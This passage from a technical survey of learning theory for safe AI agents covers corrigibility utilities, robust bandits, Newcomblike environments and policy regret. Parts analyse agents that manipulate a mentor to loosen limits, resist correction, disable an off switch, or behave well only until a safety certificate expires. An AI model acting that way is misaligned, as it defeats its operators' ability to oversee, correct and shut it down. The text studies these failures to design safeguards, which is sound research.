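Mentee and Kosoy's agent both maximise reward, so they may gain by influencing a mentor to permit more. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues imitate the mentor without using rewards, so they have no such incentive, though they could still influence the mentor by accident. The pessimistic agent has some protection, since a new way of manipulating the mentor would be an unprecedented event.

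The agents in these results cannot edit the rule that determines when they ask for help. A designer could add such edits to the list of actions, and Kosoy's agent would then sensibly delegate an edit unless it was confident that the advisor might make the same one. But the regret bound assumes that the agent runs one algorithm throughout. To cover edits, the agent's hypotheses would also have to predict how the edited agent would act. Without those predictions, it would be like the ignorant agents of Everitt and colleagues, which treat an edit as harmless because they expect to go on acting as before. The agent would also have no chance to ask for help before radiation or an intruder deleted the rule.

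### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also puts constraints into the agent's utility function. A corrigible agent lets its operators correct it or switch it off, which a realistic agent with an ordinary goal has reason to resist. Nayebi replaces that goal with five terms: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping side effects small, and doing the task. The weights on these terms differ so much that the safety terms override the task reward.

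In a simplified version with one safety term, the agent maximises $W S+R$, where $R$ is a task reward between 0 and 1, $S$ is the safety score, and any violation lowers $S$ by at least 0.1. With $W=20$, a certain violation lowers the objective by at least 2, which is more than the task reward can offset. But if a violation lowers it by exactly 2, a 1 per cent risk of one has an expected effect of only 0.02, so the agent would accept that risk for a task gain of 0.03. A larger $W$ reduces the risks the agent will accept, but it also magnifies errors in $S$. If the agent has learned $S$ from data and its estimate is off by 0.01, the objective is off by 0.2 when $W=20$ and by 2 when $W=200$.

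With learned terms, the guarantee is therefore a bound on the probability of a violation, which may be above zero. Nayebi proves such a bound for agents that act over many steps and create successors, if the agent has learned each term to within a small average error and plans almost optimally. Small probabilities can still add up over many steps. A bound of 1 in 100,000 per step would allow about a 1 per cent chance of a violation over a thousand steps and would guarantee very little after a few hundred thousand.

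A realistic agent with this utility function has a reason to keep deference as its highest priority. The same tendency that makes an ordinary realistic agent resist correction protects the constraint in this case, but it does not protect against an attacker who changes the code from outside.

For that case, Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses a reduction from the halting problem, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops.

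1. Take any program $q$.
2. Build an agent that obeys its operators while running $q$ in the background, one step at a time, and disables its off switch if $q$ ever stops.
3. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when $q$ stops.
4. A checker that gave the right answer for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

The result rules out a universal checker, but designers can still prove that particular agents are safe and refuse to run any agent without such a proof. They would then reject some safe agents.

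The question becomes decidable if it concerns only a fixed number of steps, because a checker can work through everything the agent might do in that time. Nayebi shows that an efficient randomised procedure can certify safety over a finite horizon. Random checks can still miss violations. If a modified agent misbehaves in at least 1 per cent of simulated runs, the chance that 459 runs are all clean is less than 1 per cent. Detecting rarer violations takes more runs, and the simulation has to match the world the agent will act in. An agent that counts its steps can also behave well until the certificate expires and misbehave afterwards. Operators could renew the certificate at regular intervals, but a failed check helps them only if the agent still lets them switch it off.

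## Learning when no hypothesis describes the world exactly

The guarantees for Mentee and for Kosoy's delegating agent require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider such assumptions often unrealistic, especially for agents that act in the physical world. The condition is even harder to meet when the environment contains other learners, because a strategy that does well against every strategy in some class often lies outside that class. Reflective oracles partly solve this problem.

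### Settling on a false hypothesis

Suppose an agent watches a lamp that flashes green or red every minute. Before each flash the agent can bet, which pays 1 on green and nothing on red, or pass, which pays 0.8. At first it considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the lamp is green 90 per cent of the time or that it is green 20 per cent of the time. In fact the lamp is green 65 per cent of the time.

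Each green flash multiplies the odds in favour of 90 per cent by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each red flash divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After 65 green flashes and 35 red ones, the odds are

$$\frac{4.5^{65}}{8^{35}}\approx 7\times10^{10}$$

to one. The agent is now almost certain that a bet is worth 0.9, so it bets every minute and earns 0.65 on average when it could have 0.8. More data only makes it more confident. Bayesian updating favours the hypothesis that predicts the flashes least badly, which need not be the one that recommends the better action.

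Adding a hypothesis for every possible frequency works for this lamp, but *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that no-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that covers every environment. Low regret on a larger class of hypotheses also doesn't guarantee low regret in a world that the class still leaves out. A forum essay on infra-Bayesianism, the theory described below, gives an example. Suppose every hypothesis treats the flashes as independent, and a careless action always loses 1. One policy is to act carelessly for as long as the flashes alternate between red and green, starting with red, and carefully ever after. Under any hypothesis in the class, independent flashes soon break the pattern, so the policy loses at most about 2.2 in expectation over the agent's life. If the lamp does alternate, the policy loses 1 every minute forever.

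Nobody would choose that policy on purpose, but a Bayes-optimal agent can also go wrong. In another example from the essay, the agent keeps receiving messages in Morse code that promise a long run of rewards if it acts carelessly until minute 1,000. When the rewards do not arrive, new messages make the same promise for minute 10,000. If the agent's prior contains few other explanations for the messages, it can keep complying for a substantial part of its life.

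Some rich priors do better. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalised version of the universal mixture behind AIXI learns that every second bit of a sequence is 0, even if no program could produce the bits in between. They left open the case where the regularity is noisy, for instance when every second bit is 0 only 80 per cent of the time.

### Competing with the best policy in hindsight

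The usual approach when every hypothesis is false is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, review why this is hard. Even in supervised learning, where a program learns to label examples, some problems that are easy under realizability (when some hypothesis is exactly right) become computationally intractable without it.

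The difficulty grows when the agent's choices determine what it observes. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and sees only that arm's result. Regret against the best of $K$ unrelated arms grows like $\sqrt{KT}$ over $T$ rounds. If each arm is a setting of twenty switches, there are about a million arms, and average regret per round falls below 0.1 only after about 100 million rounds (taking the constant as 1). With infinitely many arms and no structure, no useful bound exists. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of reinforcement learning problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length.

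Regret in hindsight is also a poor benchmark for an embedded agent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day while drivers adjust their habits in response. Regret in hindsight compares each day's result with what another setting would have achieved on that day, after the same history. But if the city had used the other setting all along, the history would have been different and drivers would have formed different habits.

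### Hypotheses that leave something open

In episode 14 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a theory for learners that cannot assume their hypotheses include the environment. Its hypotheses constrain what can happen without fixing all the probabilities. The theory expresses these constraints using credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions.

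Economists have long used sets of probabilities to explain the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains 100 balls, some red and some black, in unknown proportions. People typically value a bet that pays \$100 if a red ball is drawn at less than \$50, and they value the same bet on black equally low. No single probability explains both prices, because the values of the two bets would add up to \$100. But someone who allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges each bet by its worst case would value both at \$40.

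A robust bandit, which Kosoy originally called an imprecise bandit, applies this idea to learning. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to each arm $x$. In every round the learner picks an arm $x_t$, an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it. The reward $r(x_t,y_t)$ is a known function of the arm and the outcome. The best reward that a learner could guarantee if it knew $h$ is

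$$V_h=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h(x)}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

and regret over $T$ rounds compares the learner with that guarantee under the true hypothesis:

$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and it can respond to everything the learner has done. In Kosoy's city example, residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips but divide them between the beach and the cinema for unpredictable reasons. A hypothesis that specifies only the average number of trips is true as long as that average is right, and several hypotheses can be true at once.

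### An example with two arms

Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0, and the learner considers two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Chance that arm A wins | Chance that arm B wins | Best guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 50% to 90% | 30% to 100% | 0.5, from A |
| $h_2$ | 20% to 60% | 40% | 0.4, from B |

The learner starts with A, which offers the highest guarantee under either hypothesis. As long as A's reward averages 0.5, the learner has no regret under either hypothesis and never needs to determine which is true. Suppose instead that $h_2$ is true and the adversary lets A win 30 per cent of the time. After 100 rounds the average is about 0.3, more than four standard errors below 0.5. The learner then rejects $h_1$ and switches to B, having lost about $100\times(0.4-0.3)=10$.

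Now suppose that $h_1$ is true but the arms win more often than it guarantees, with A winning 70 per cent of the time and B 95 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner stays with A and earns about 700. The benchmark is 500, so its regret is about −200. Compared with the best arm in hindsight, which would have earned 950, its regret is about 250. The robust standard does not count that shortfall, and this weaker requirement makes guarantees possible in harder problems.

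With only two arms, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits would also achieve low robust regret. The new theory is useful when there are too many arms to try them all.

### How fast a robust learner can learn

Kosoy's first bound covers infinitely many arms, provided that each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible and picks the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set. Over $N$ rounds its regret is at most of order

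$$R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N,$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with $N$. Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations, and $R$ measures how large the hypotheses are in a suitable scale. The number of arms does not appear.

The factor $S$ measures the angle at which the equations cut the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If they only graze the edge, $S$ is small and the bound is large, because a tiny error in the hypothesis can greatly change which outcomes are allowed. The restriction to equations also matters. Kosoy reports that simple cases where each hypothesis only puts a lower limit on the expected reward often have poor bounds.

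Appel and Kosoy developed a more general theory, based on the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how costly it is to learn while acting. For ordinary hypotheses, let $f^M(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ under model $M$, and let $\overline M$ be the learner's current estimate. The coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{M}\Big\{\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[f^M(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\overline M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

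where $D$ is a distance between probability distributions. The learner chooses probabilities $p$ for its actions. The maximum then finds the worst regret among models that those actions could hardly tell apart from the estimate. If the coefficient is small, in each round the learner either loses little or gets evidence against its estimate.

For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy replace $D$ with a one-sided distance. An estimate that arm A wins 70 per cent of the time counts as close to the hypothesis "50 to 90 per cent" because 70 per cent lies within that range. They also give partial weight to models slightly beyond the cutoff at $\varepsilon^2$, and they measure the learner's reward by its current estimate.

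Their estimates come from a prediction market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the market's total squared error against a true hypothesis is at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

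If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, this method gives regret of order $\sqrt T$, apart from the effect of estimation error. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can achieve regret of order $T^q$ for any $q<1$. The upper and lower bounds do not match between these two cases, but they still identify which classes allow regret of order $T^q$ for some $q<1$ when estimation is feasible.

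For Kosoy's linear problem, the new method reduces the dependence on the dimension from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. With ten dimensions, the learner reaches a given average regret in about a hundredth of the time. For robust reinforcement learning with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

again ignoring logarithms. An earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better in the long run, but the long run is far away. If both bounds use the same scale for rewards and have constants of 1, the new one is smaller only after about $S^7A$ episodes. With 20 states and 4 actions, that is about five billion. The environment also resets after each episode, which removes traps, and Appel and Kosoy do not have an efficient algorithm.

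### A fast algorithm and its limits

Kosoy and Pathak found a linear case where a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. The arms $x$ and outcomes $y$ are points in two balls. The true hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy

$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

for unknown $B$, $C$ and $d$. Write an arm and an average outcome together as one vector, $w=(1,x,y)$. The equation then confines $w$ to an unknown flat subspace, and the learner approximates it with an ellipsoid that it stretches as evidence comes in. In its simpler form, the algorithm works as follows.

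1. Start with the ellipsoid $\{w: w^{\top}V^{-1}w\le1\}$, where $V$ is a small multiple of the identity matrix.
2. For each arm, treat as possible only those average outcomes for which $w$ lies inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has no possible outcome, choose it. Otherwise choose the arm with the best worst case.
3. Play that arm for $n$ rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the resulting vector $\overline w$ lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid in that direction by replacing $V$ with $V+\overline w\,\overline w^{\top}$. Then return to step 2.

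The small ellipsoid leaves out much of what the adversary can do, so the learner begins with high hopes for every arm. If the average lands inside the ellipsoid, the arm paid about as much as promised, and the block of $n$ rounds costs at most about $\sqrt n$ in regret. If it lands outside, the learner may lose the full $n$. But each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so this happens only about $\log n$ times. The total regret is about

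$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $n=T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, each block lasts 10,000 rounds, and the regret is about 10,000 before logarithms and constants.

The faster version ends a block as soon as the outcomes so far are informative enough, and it penalises outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of excluding them. This reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 in the same example. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT 6 Astra found this improvement from their notes. In general, no learner can do better than $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, where that limit applies.

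Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious limitation, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations multiply the arm, outcome and hypothesis together. In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

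### How much the guarantee leaves out

The forum essay concludes that infra-Bayesian guarantees for general environments are still fairly weak, though better than the classical ones. Its main criticism is that regret is measured only against the guaranteed reward. In the two-arm example, a learner that earns 0.7 per round from A when only 0.5 was guaranteed could throw away 0.2 in every round and still have no regret. The essay also gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. This is better than any of its hypotheses guaranteed, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

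The guarantee improves if the learner's class includes a stronger true hypothesis. If the class included "A wins at least 70 per cent of the time", the benchmark in that example would be 700, and the learner could not waste any reward. Appel and Kosoy note that low regret on every hypothesis in the class makes the average reward approach or exceed the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. It is difficult to find a class that is small enough for the agent to use but still captures most of what is favourable in its environment.

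One proposal was to include hypotheses that everything unrelated to the stove causes an average loss of at most $c$. According to the essay, such a hypothesis needs a time frame. A rule such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100" fails in a world with ever longer runs of good and bad luck. A rule about the agent's entire life would be impossible to test in time, since the stove might burn the agent for half its life and then produce gold.

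A commenter on the forum replied that the bound does not forbid touching the stove, but natural algorithms would not touch it unless a plausible hypothesis recommended it, because they follow the best policy of some such hypothesis. The commenter also suggested that some exploration may be unavoidable, since no agent without a perfect model can rule out that touching the stove will help in some way. This is a reasonable defence of the algorithms, but the theory was meant to prove good behaviour, and here it relies on the algorithm being sensibly designed.

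Other critics think planning for the worst is too pessimistic, since people do not assume that everything beyond their control will go as badly as possible. The theory is less pessimistic than this suggests, because regret compares the learner's performance with what is achievable under each hypothesis. Under a hypothesis in which a meteor destroys everything whatever the agent does, every action has zero regret, so the agent can concentrate on its other hypotheses. However, a single hypothesis that allows for both a strike and a miss makes the agent plan as if the meteor will strike. The agent's pessimism therefore depends on how much of their uncertainty its designers spread across separate hypotheses and how much they put inside the credal set of a single hypothesis.

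### An agent simulated inside its world

Robust bandits still place the learner outside the world and don't limit its memory. *The World Is Bigger!* instead starts with an agent that the environment simulates. The environment must be able to run any program, and each part of it must change by the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton.

The agent is a patch of cells, as in Orseau and Ring's example, but here some cells receive inputs, some produce outputs and the rest hold its internal state. If the surroundings affect the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with hidden states, except that there are infinitely many. This condition restores the boundary between agent and environment, so the model captures the agent's small size but excludes side channels such as radiation.

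The paper gives such an agent an unusual objective, called interactivity:

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour}).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, which includes both inputs and outputs. An agent scores low if it repeats itself, because its future is simple, or if it behaves randomly, because its past does not help to predict its future. The highest achievable score depends on the agent's capacity. Under a practical version of the measure based on prediction errors, an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal.

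That last result depends heavily on the objective. The practical version measures how much continued learning reduces prediction errors, so an agent whose predictor stops changing scores zero by definition. The result does not show that an agent with a different goal must keep learning. The objective is still a demanding test. In experiments where the agent observed only its own actions, standard deep networks soon lost their interactivity, whereas networks without nonlinear steps sustained it and performed better as their size increased.

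### What low regret requires an agent to know

If an agent cannot hold an exact model of its world, one might hope that it could do well without any model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that this is impossible for a broad enough set of tasks. The tasks are bets on what will happen after a given sequence of actions. Suppose the event has probability $p$, let $m=|p-\tfrac12|$, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent bets the wrong way. Its regret, as a fraction of what the best bet would earn, is

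$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For an event with an 80 per cent chance, $m=0.3$ and $\delta=0.75w$. If the agent's regret $\delta$ on this bet is 0.03, the probability $w$ that it bets the wrong way is 4 per cent. An agent with low average regret over many such bets must therefore have some way of predicting which events are likely.

From a simple bet, one can infer only whether the agent considers an event more likely than not. Nayebi varies the bets to recover the agent's probabilities. When the agent can see the full state of the environment, it bets on whether a given transition will occur more than $k$ times in $n$ attempts, for every $k$. Its estimate of the transition's probability can be inferred from the value of $k$ at which it changes its bet. With $n=10{,}000$ and an average regret of 0.02, the recovered probabilities are within about 0.05 of the true ones on average, ignoring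 a small correction.

A similar argument shows that the agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80 per cent chance after one and a 20 per cent chance after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two histories must bet the same way after both, and its average regret on the two bets is 0.375. An agent with low regret must therefore remember any difference that often matters to its bets.

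Nayebi assumes a finite environment and, to recover transition probabilities, also assumes that every state is reachable from every other. The theorems require the agent to know only what the tasks test, so they are compatible with the account of an agent simulated inside a larger world. A small agent can have low regret on a limited set of tasks if its memory can hold the distinctions those tasks require. An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 internal states. If the tasks require it to tell apart more than 1,024 kinds of history, it must confuse some of them, and its regret cannot fall to zero.

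A credal set can express such a partial model, because it can specify what matters to the tasks and leave the rest open. But Nayebi's theorems do not carry over directly to robust regret, because they compare the agent with the best bet under the true probabilities, a stricter benchmark than the best guaranteed reward. In the two-arm example, the learner can earn 0.5 from A forever without finding out which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak's learner likewise never learns about directions that the adversary does not use. An agent with low robust regret may therefore know much less about its world than one that meets Nayebi's standard.

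## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

An environment can react to an agent's policy as well as its actions. Suppose a company tests self-driving cars by choosing a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style a car is using, so they treat both the same, and the careful days go better. The company then makes every car careful. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, so journeys take much longer than the test suggested and some of the safety gain disappears. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* to introduce problems in which rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. A single agent then faces an equilibrium problem, because its best policy depends on the environment's response, which depends on the policy.

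### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box that holds \$1,000 and an opaque box. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take one box, and has left it empty otherwise. Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs:

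| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 15 | 5 |

The two main theories of rational choice disagree about this case. Let $s$ be the prediction and $r(a,s)$ the payoff of action $a$. The theories value the action as

$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,r(a,s),\qquad\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_s P(s)\,r(a,s).$$

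Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 9 and taking both has an expected value of 6. Causal decision theory uses the same $P(s)$ for both actions, because nothing the agent does now can change a prediction already made. Taking both boxes then yields 5 more whatever the prediction was.

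In Death in Damascus, a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will come for the agent tomorrow and has already chosen a city by predicting where the agent will be.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory has trouble settling on an action here. When it is about to stay in Damascus, it expects Death there and would rather flee, but when it is about to flee, it would rather stay. In the version Bell and colleagues study, Death knows the probabilities in the agent's policy but not how a random choice will turn out. An agent that flees with probability $p$ earns $20p(1-p)$ on average, which is 5 at $p=1/2$ and 0 if the agent is certain to do either. The optimal policy is therefore random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always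 has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Ratifiable policies

A ratifiable policy is one that still looks best once the environment has responded to the fact that the agent follows it. Let $q_\pi(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ when the environment has responded to policy $\pi$. Then $\pi$ is ratifiable if

$$\pi(a)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ q_\pi(a)=\max_b q_\pi(b).$$

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box with probability $p$, and the predictor expects one box with the same probability. Taking one box is worth $10p$ and taking both is worth $10p+5$, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. But averaged over both actions, the policy earns $5+5p$, so the optimal policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. In Death in Damascus, the even mixture is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy.

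Bell and colleagues proved that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. These learners, which include Q-learning, estimate the value of each action and choose the highest-valued one more and more reliably. Suppose such a learner's policy settles down and its estimates become accurate for that policy. If the policy still favoured an inferior action, that action would have a lower estimate and the learner would move away from it. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that keeps exploring can therefore converge only to taking both boxes, because it compares the two actions under the same predictions and taking both earns more. A learner that stops exploring might settle on one box, but only because it no longer tests the alternative.

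The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, each action has a fixed expected reward, and the problem becomes an ordinary one. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility in a Newcomb-like problem. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code knows the probabilities.

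A ratifiable policy can be far worse than the best one. In another of their examples, an agent chooses the first of two actions with probability $x$. The reward for that action is $1-100(x-\tfrac12)^2$, and the reward for the other is always 1 less. The best policy has $x=0.505$ and earns about 0.5. But a learner that only compares the two actions finds that the first has the higher reward, so if it keeps exploring and converges, it ends up always choosing the first action and earns −24.

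### Following one case to its fixed point

In an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. If the agent flees with probability $p$, the two actions are worth

$$q(\text{Damascus})=10p,\qquad q(\text{Aleppo})=5p+10(1-p)=10-5p .$$

At $p=0.5$ these values are 5 and 7.5, so a learner shifts towards Aleppo. At $p=0.9$ they are 9 and 5.5, so it shifts back. The values are equal only at $p=2/3$, where both are about 6.67. The policy's overall value, $20p-15p^2$, also peaks there, so in this case the fixed point is optimal.

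Whether a learner gets there depends on how it turns estimates into choices. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is its estimate and $\beta$ is a temperature that falls over time. If its estimates are accurate, it is at rest when

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=10-15p .$$

This gives $p\approx0.545$ at a temperature of 10, 0.631 at 1 and 0.662 at 0.1, approaching 2/3 as the temperature falls. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, softmax agents reliably found this policy if they cooled slowly enough. An agent that cools too fast can get stuck always fleeing to Aleppo, which earns 5.

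An epsilon-greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest estimate except for rare random experiments, cannot settle on the fixed point. If it experiments 1 per cent of the time, it flees with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, so it never averages more than about 5.1. In the symmetric version it averages 0.2 instead of 5, because Death nearly always predicts where it will be.

Every such problem has a ratifiable policy if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learning agent may not find it. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy mixes them equally. When a softmax agent gets close to that mixture, what it learns moves it away. They prove that the agent almost surely never converges to any policy.

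A more familiar example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which earns −3 on average. Always playing rock earns 0, since every game is a draw, but a learner would then notice that paper beats rock and switch. In simulations, epsilon-greedy agents cycled among the three moves in ever longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax agents don't converge here either. A learner could in principle avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions, but it is unclear how practical this is.

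### Regret when the environment reacts

Ordinary regret has the same blind spot as the value-based learners. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round $t$ as $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$, so that it may depend on every action so far. If the agent's actions are $X_1,X_2,\dots$, ordinary regret against the best single action is

$$\max_y\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big].$$

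As in Kosoy's traffic-light example, this comparison changes the agent's action but not the history before it. An algorithm can even achieve low regret by finding an action that makes the adversary punish every choice in the next round. If it repeats that action, it does badly, but so does everything it is compared with. Policy regret instead uses the loss the agent would have had if it had played $y$ from the start:

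$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Suppose a predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always takes both boxes has no ordinary regret but a policy regret of about 5,000. An agent that always takes one box has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of about 5,000, because the opaque box was already filled in each round and taking both would have earned 5 more.

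Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory:

1. Choose an action $y$ that the algorithm takes in the first round with some probability $p>0$.
2. Let the adversary set every later loss to 1 if the first action was $y$, and to 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm's expected loss then grows like $pT$.
4. Playing any other action from the start would have cost nothing, so policy regret grows like $pT$ as well.
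5. Ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round every action has the same loss.

When the agent has two actions, the adversary can pick one to which the agent gives probability at least 1/2. This is a trap like Leike's heaven and hell, but ordinary regret does not measure the damage. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the construction to games with states, using an opponent who keeps responding to the agent's first-episode policy in all later episodes.

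An adversary can defeat a particular algorithm without permanently penalising it for a past action. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a probability for each arm. An adversary that copies its calculations can set each arm's loss equal to that probability. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all arms equally often, so with ten arms it loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. A player who always chose the same arm would have lost almost nothing per round.

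Learning becomes possible if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each choice for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, then give it the average loss for the batch. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary has forgotten everything else, so the remaining losses are the ones the agent would get by always playing that action. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, policy regret is at most

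$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

For EXP3 with $k$ arms, the best batch length gives a bound of about $(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. With two arms, a memory of one round and a million rounds, each batch lasts about 47 rounds and the bound is about 0.043 per round. With a memory of 100 rounds, the bound is still about 0.21 per round after a billion rounds. In the repeated Newcomb's problem above, a learner using batches of 47 rounds would observe that taking one box earns nearly 10 per round and taking both earns only a little over 5, so it would find the optimal policy, which it could not find before.

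The $T^{2/3}$ rate is nearly the best possible, even if the adversary's only reaction is to charge a fee when the agent changes its action. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved this up to logarithmic factors. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate for $K$ arms and many rounds, which is of order

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)} .$$

Playing a single arm throughout each batch is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within each batch and gives more weight to observations near a switch.

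Stronger assumptions allow faster learning. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives a policy regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, against an opponent who has limited memory, follows one fixed rule, and responds similarly to similar policies. The bound assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's models include both the true environment and the opponent's true rule.

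### Stable and optimal predictions

Predictions can also change what they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, model this with a distribution $D(\theta)$ over the data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell$ is the loss, they distinguish a stable point from an optimal one:

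$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. For predictions, stability is the equivalent of ratifiability. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

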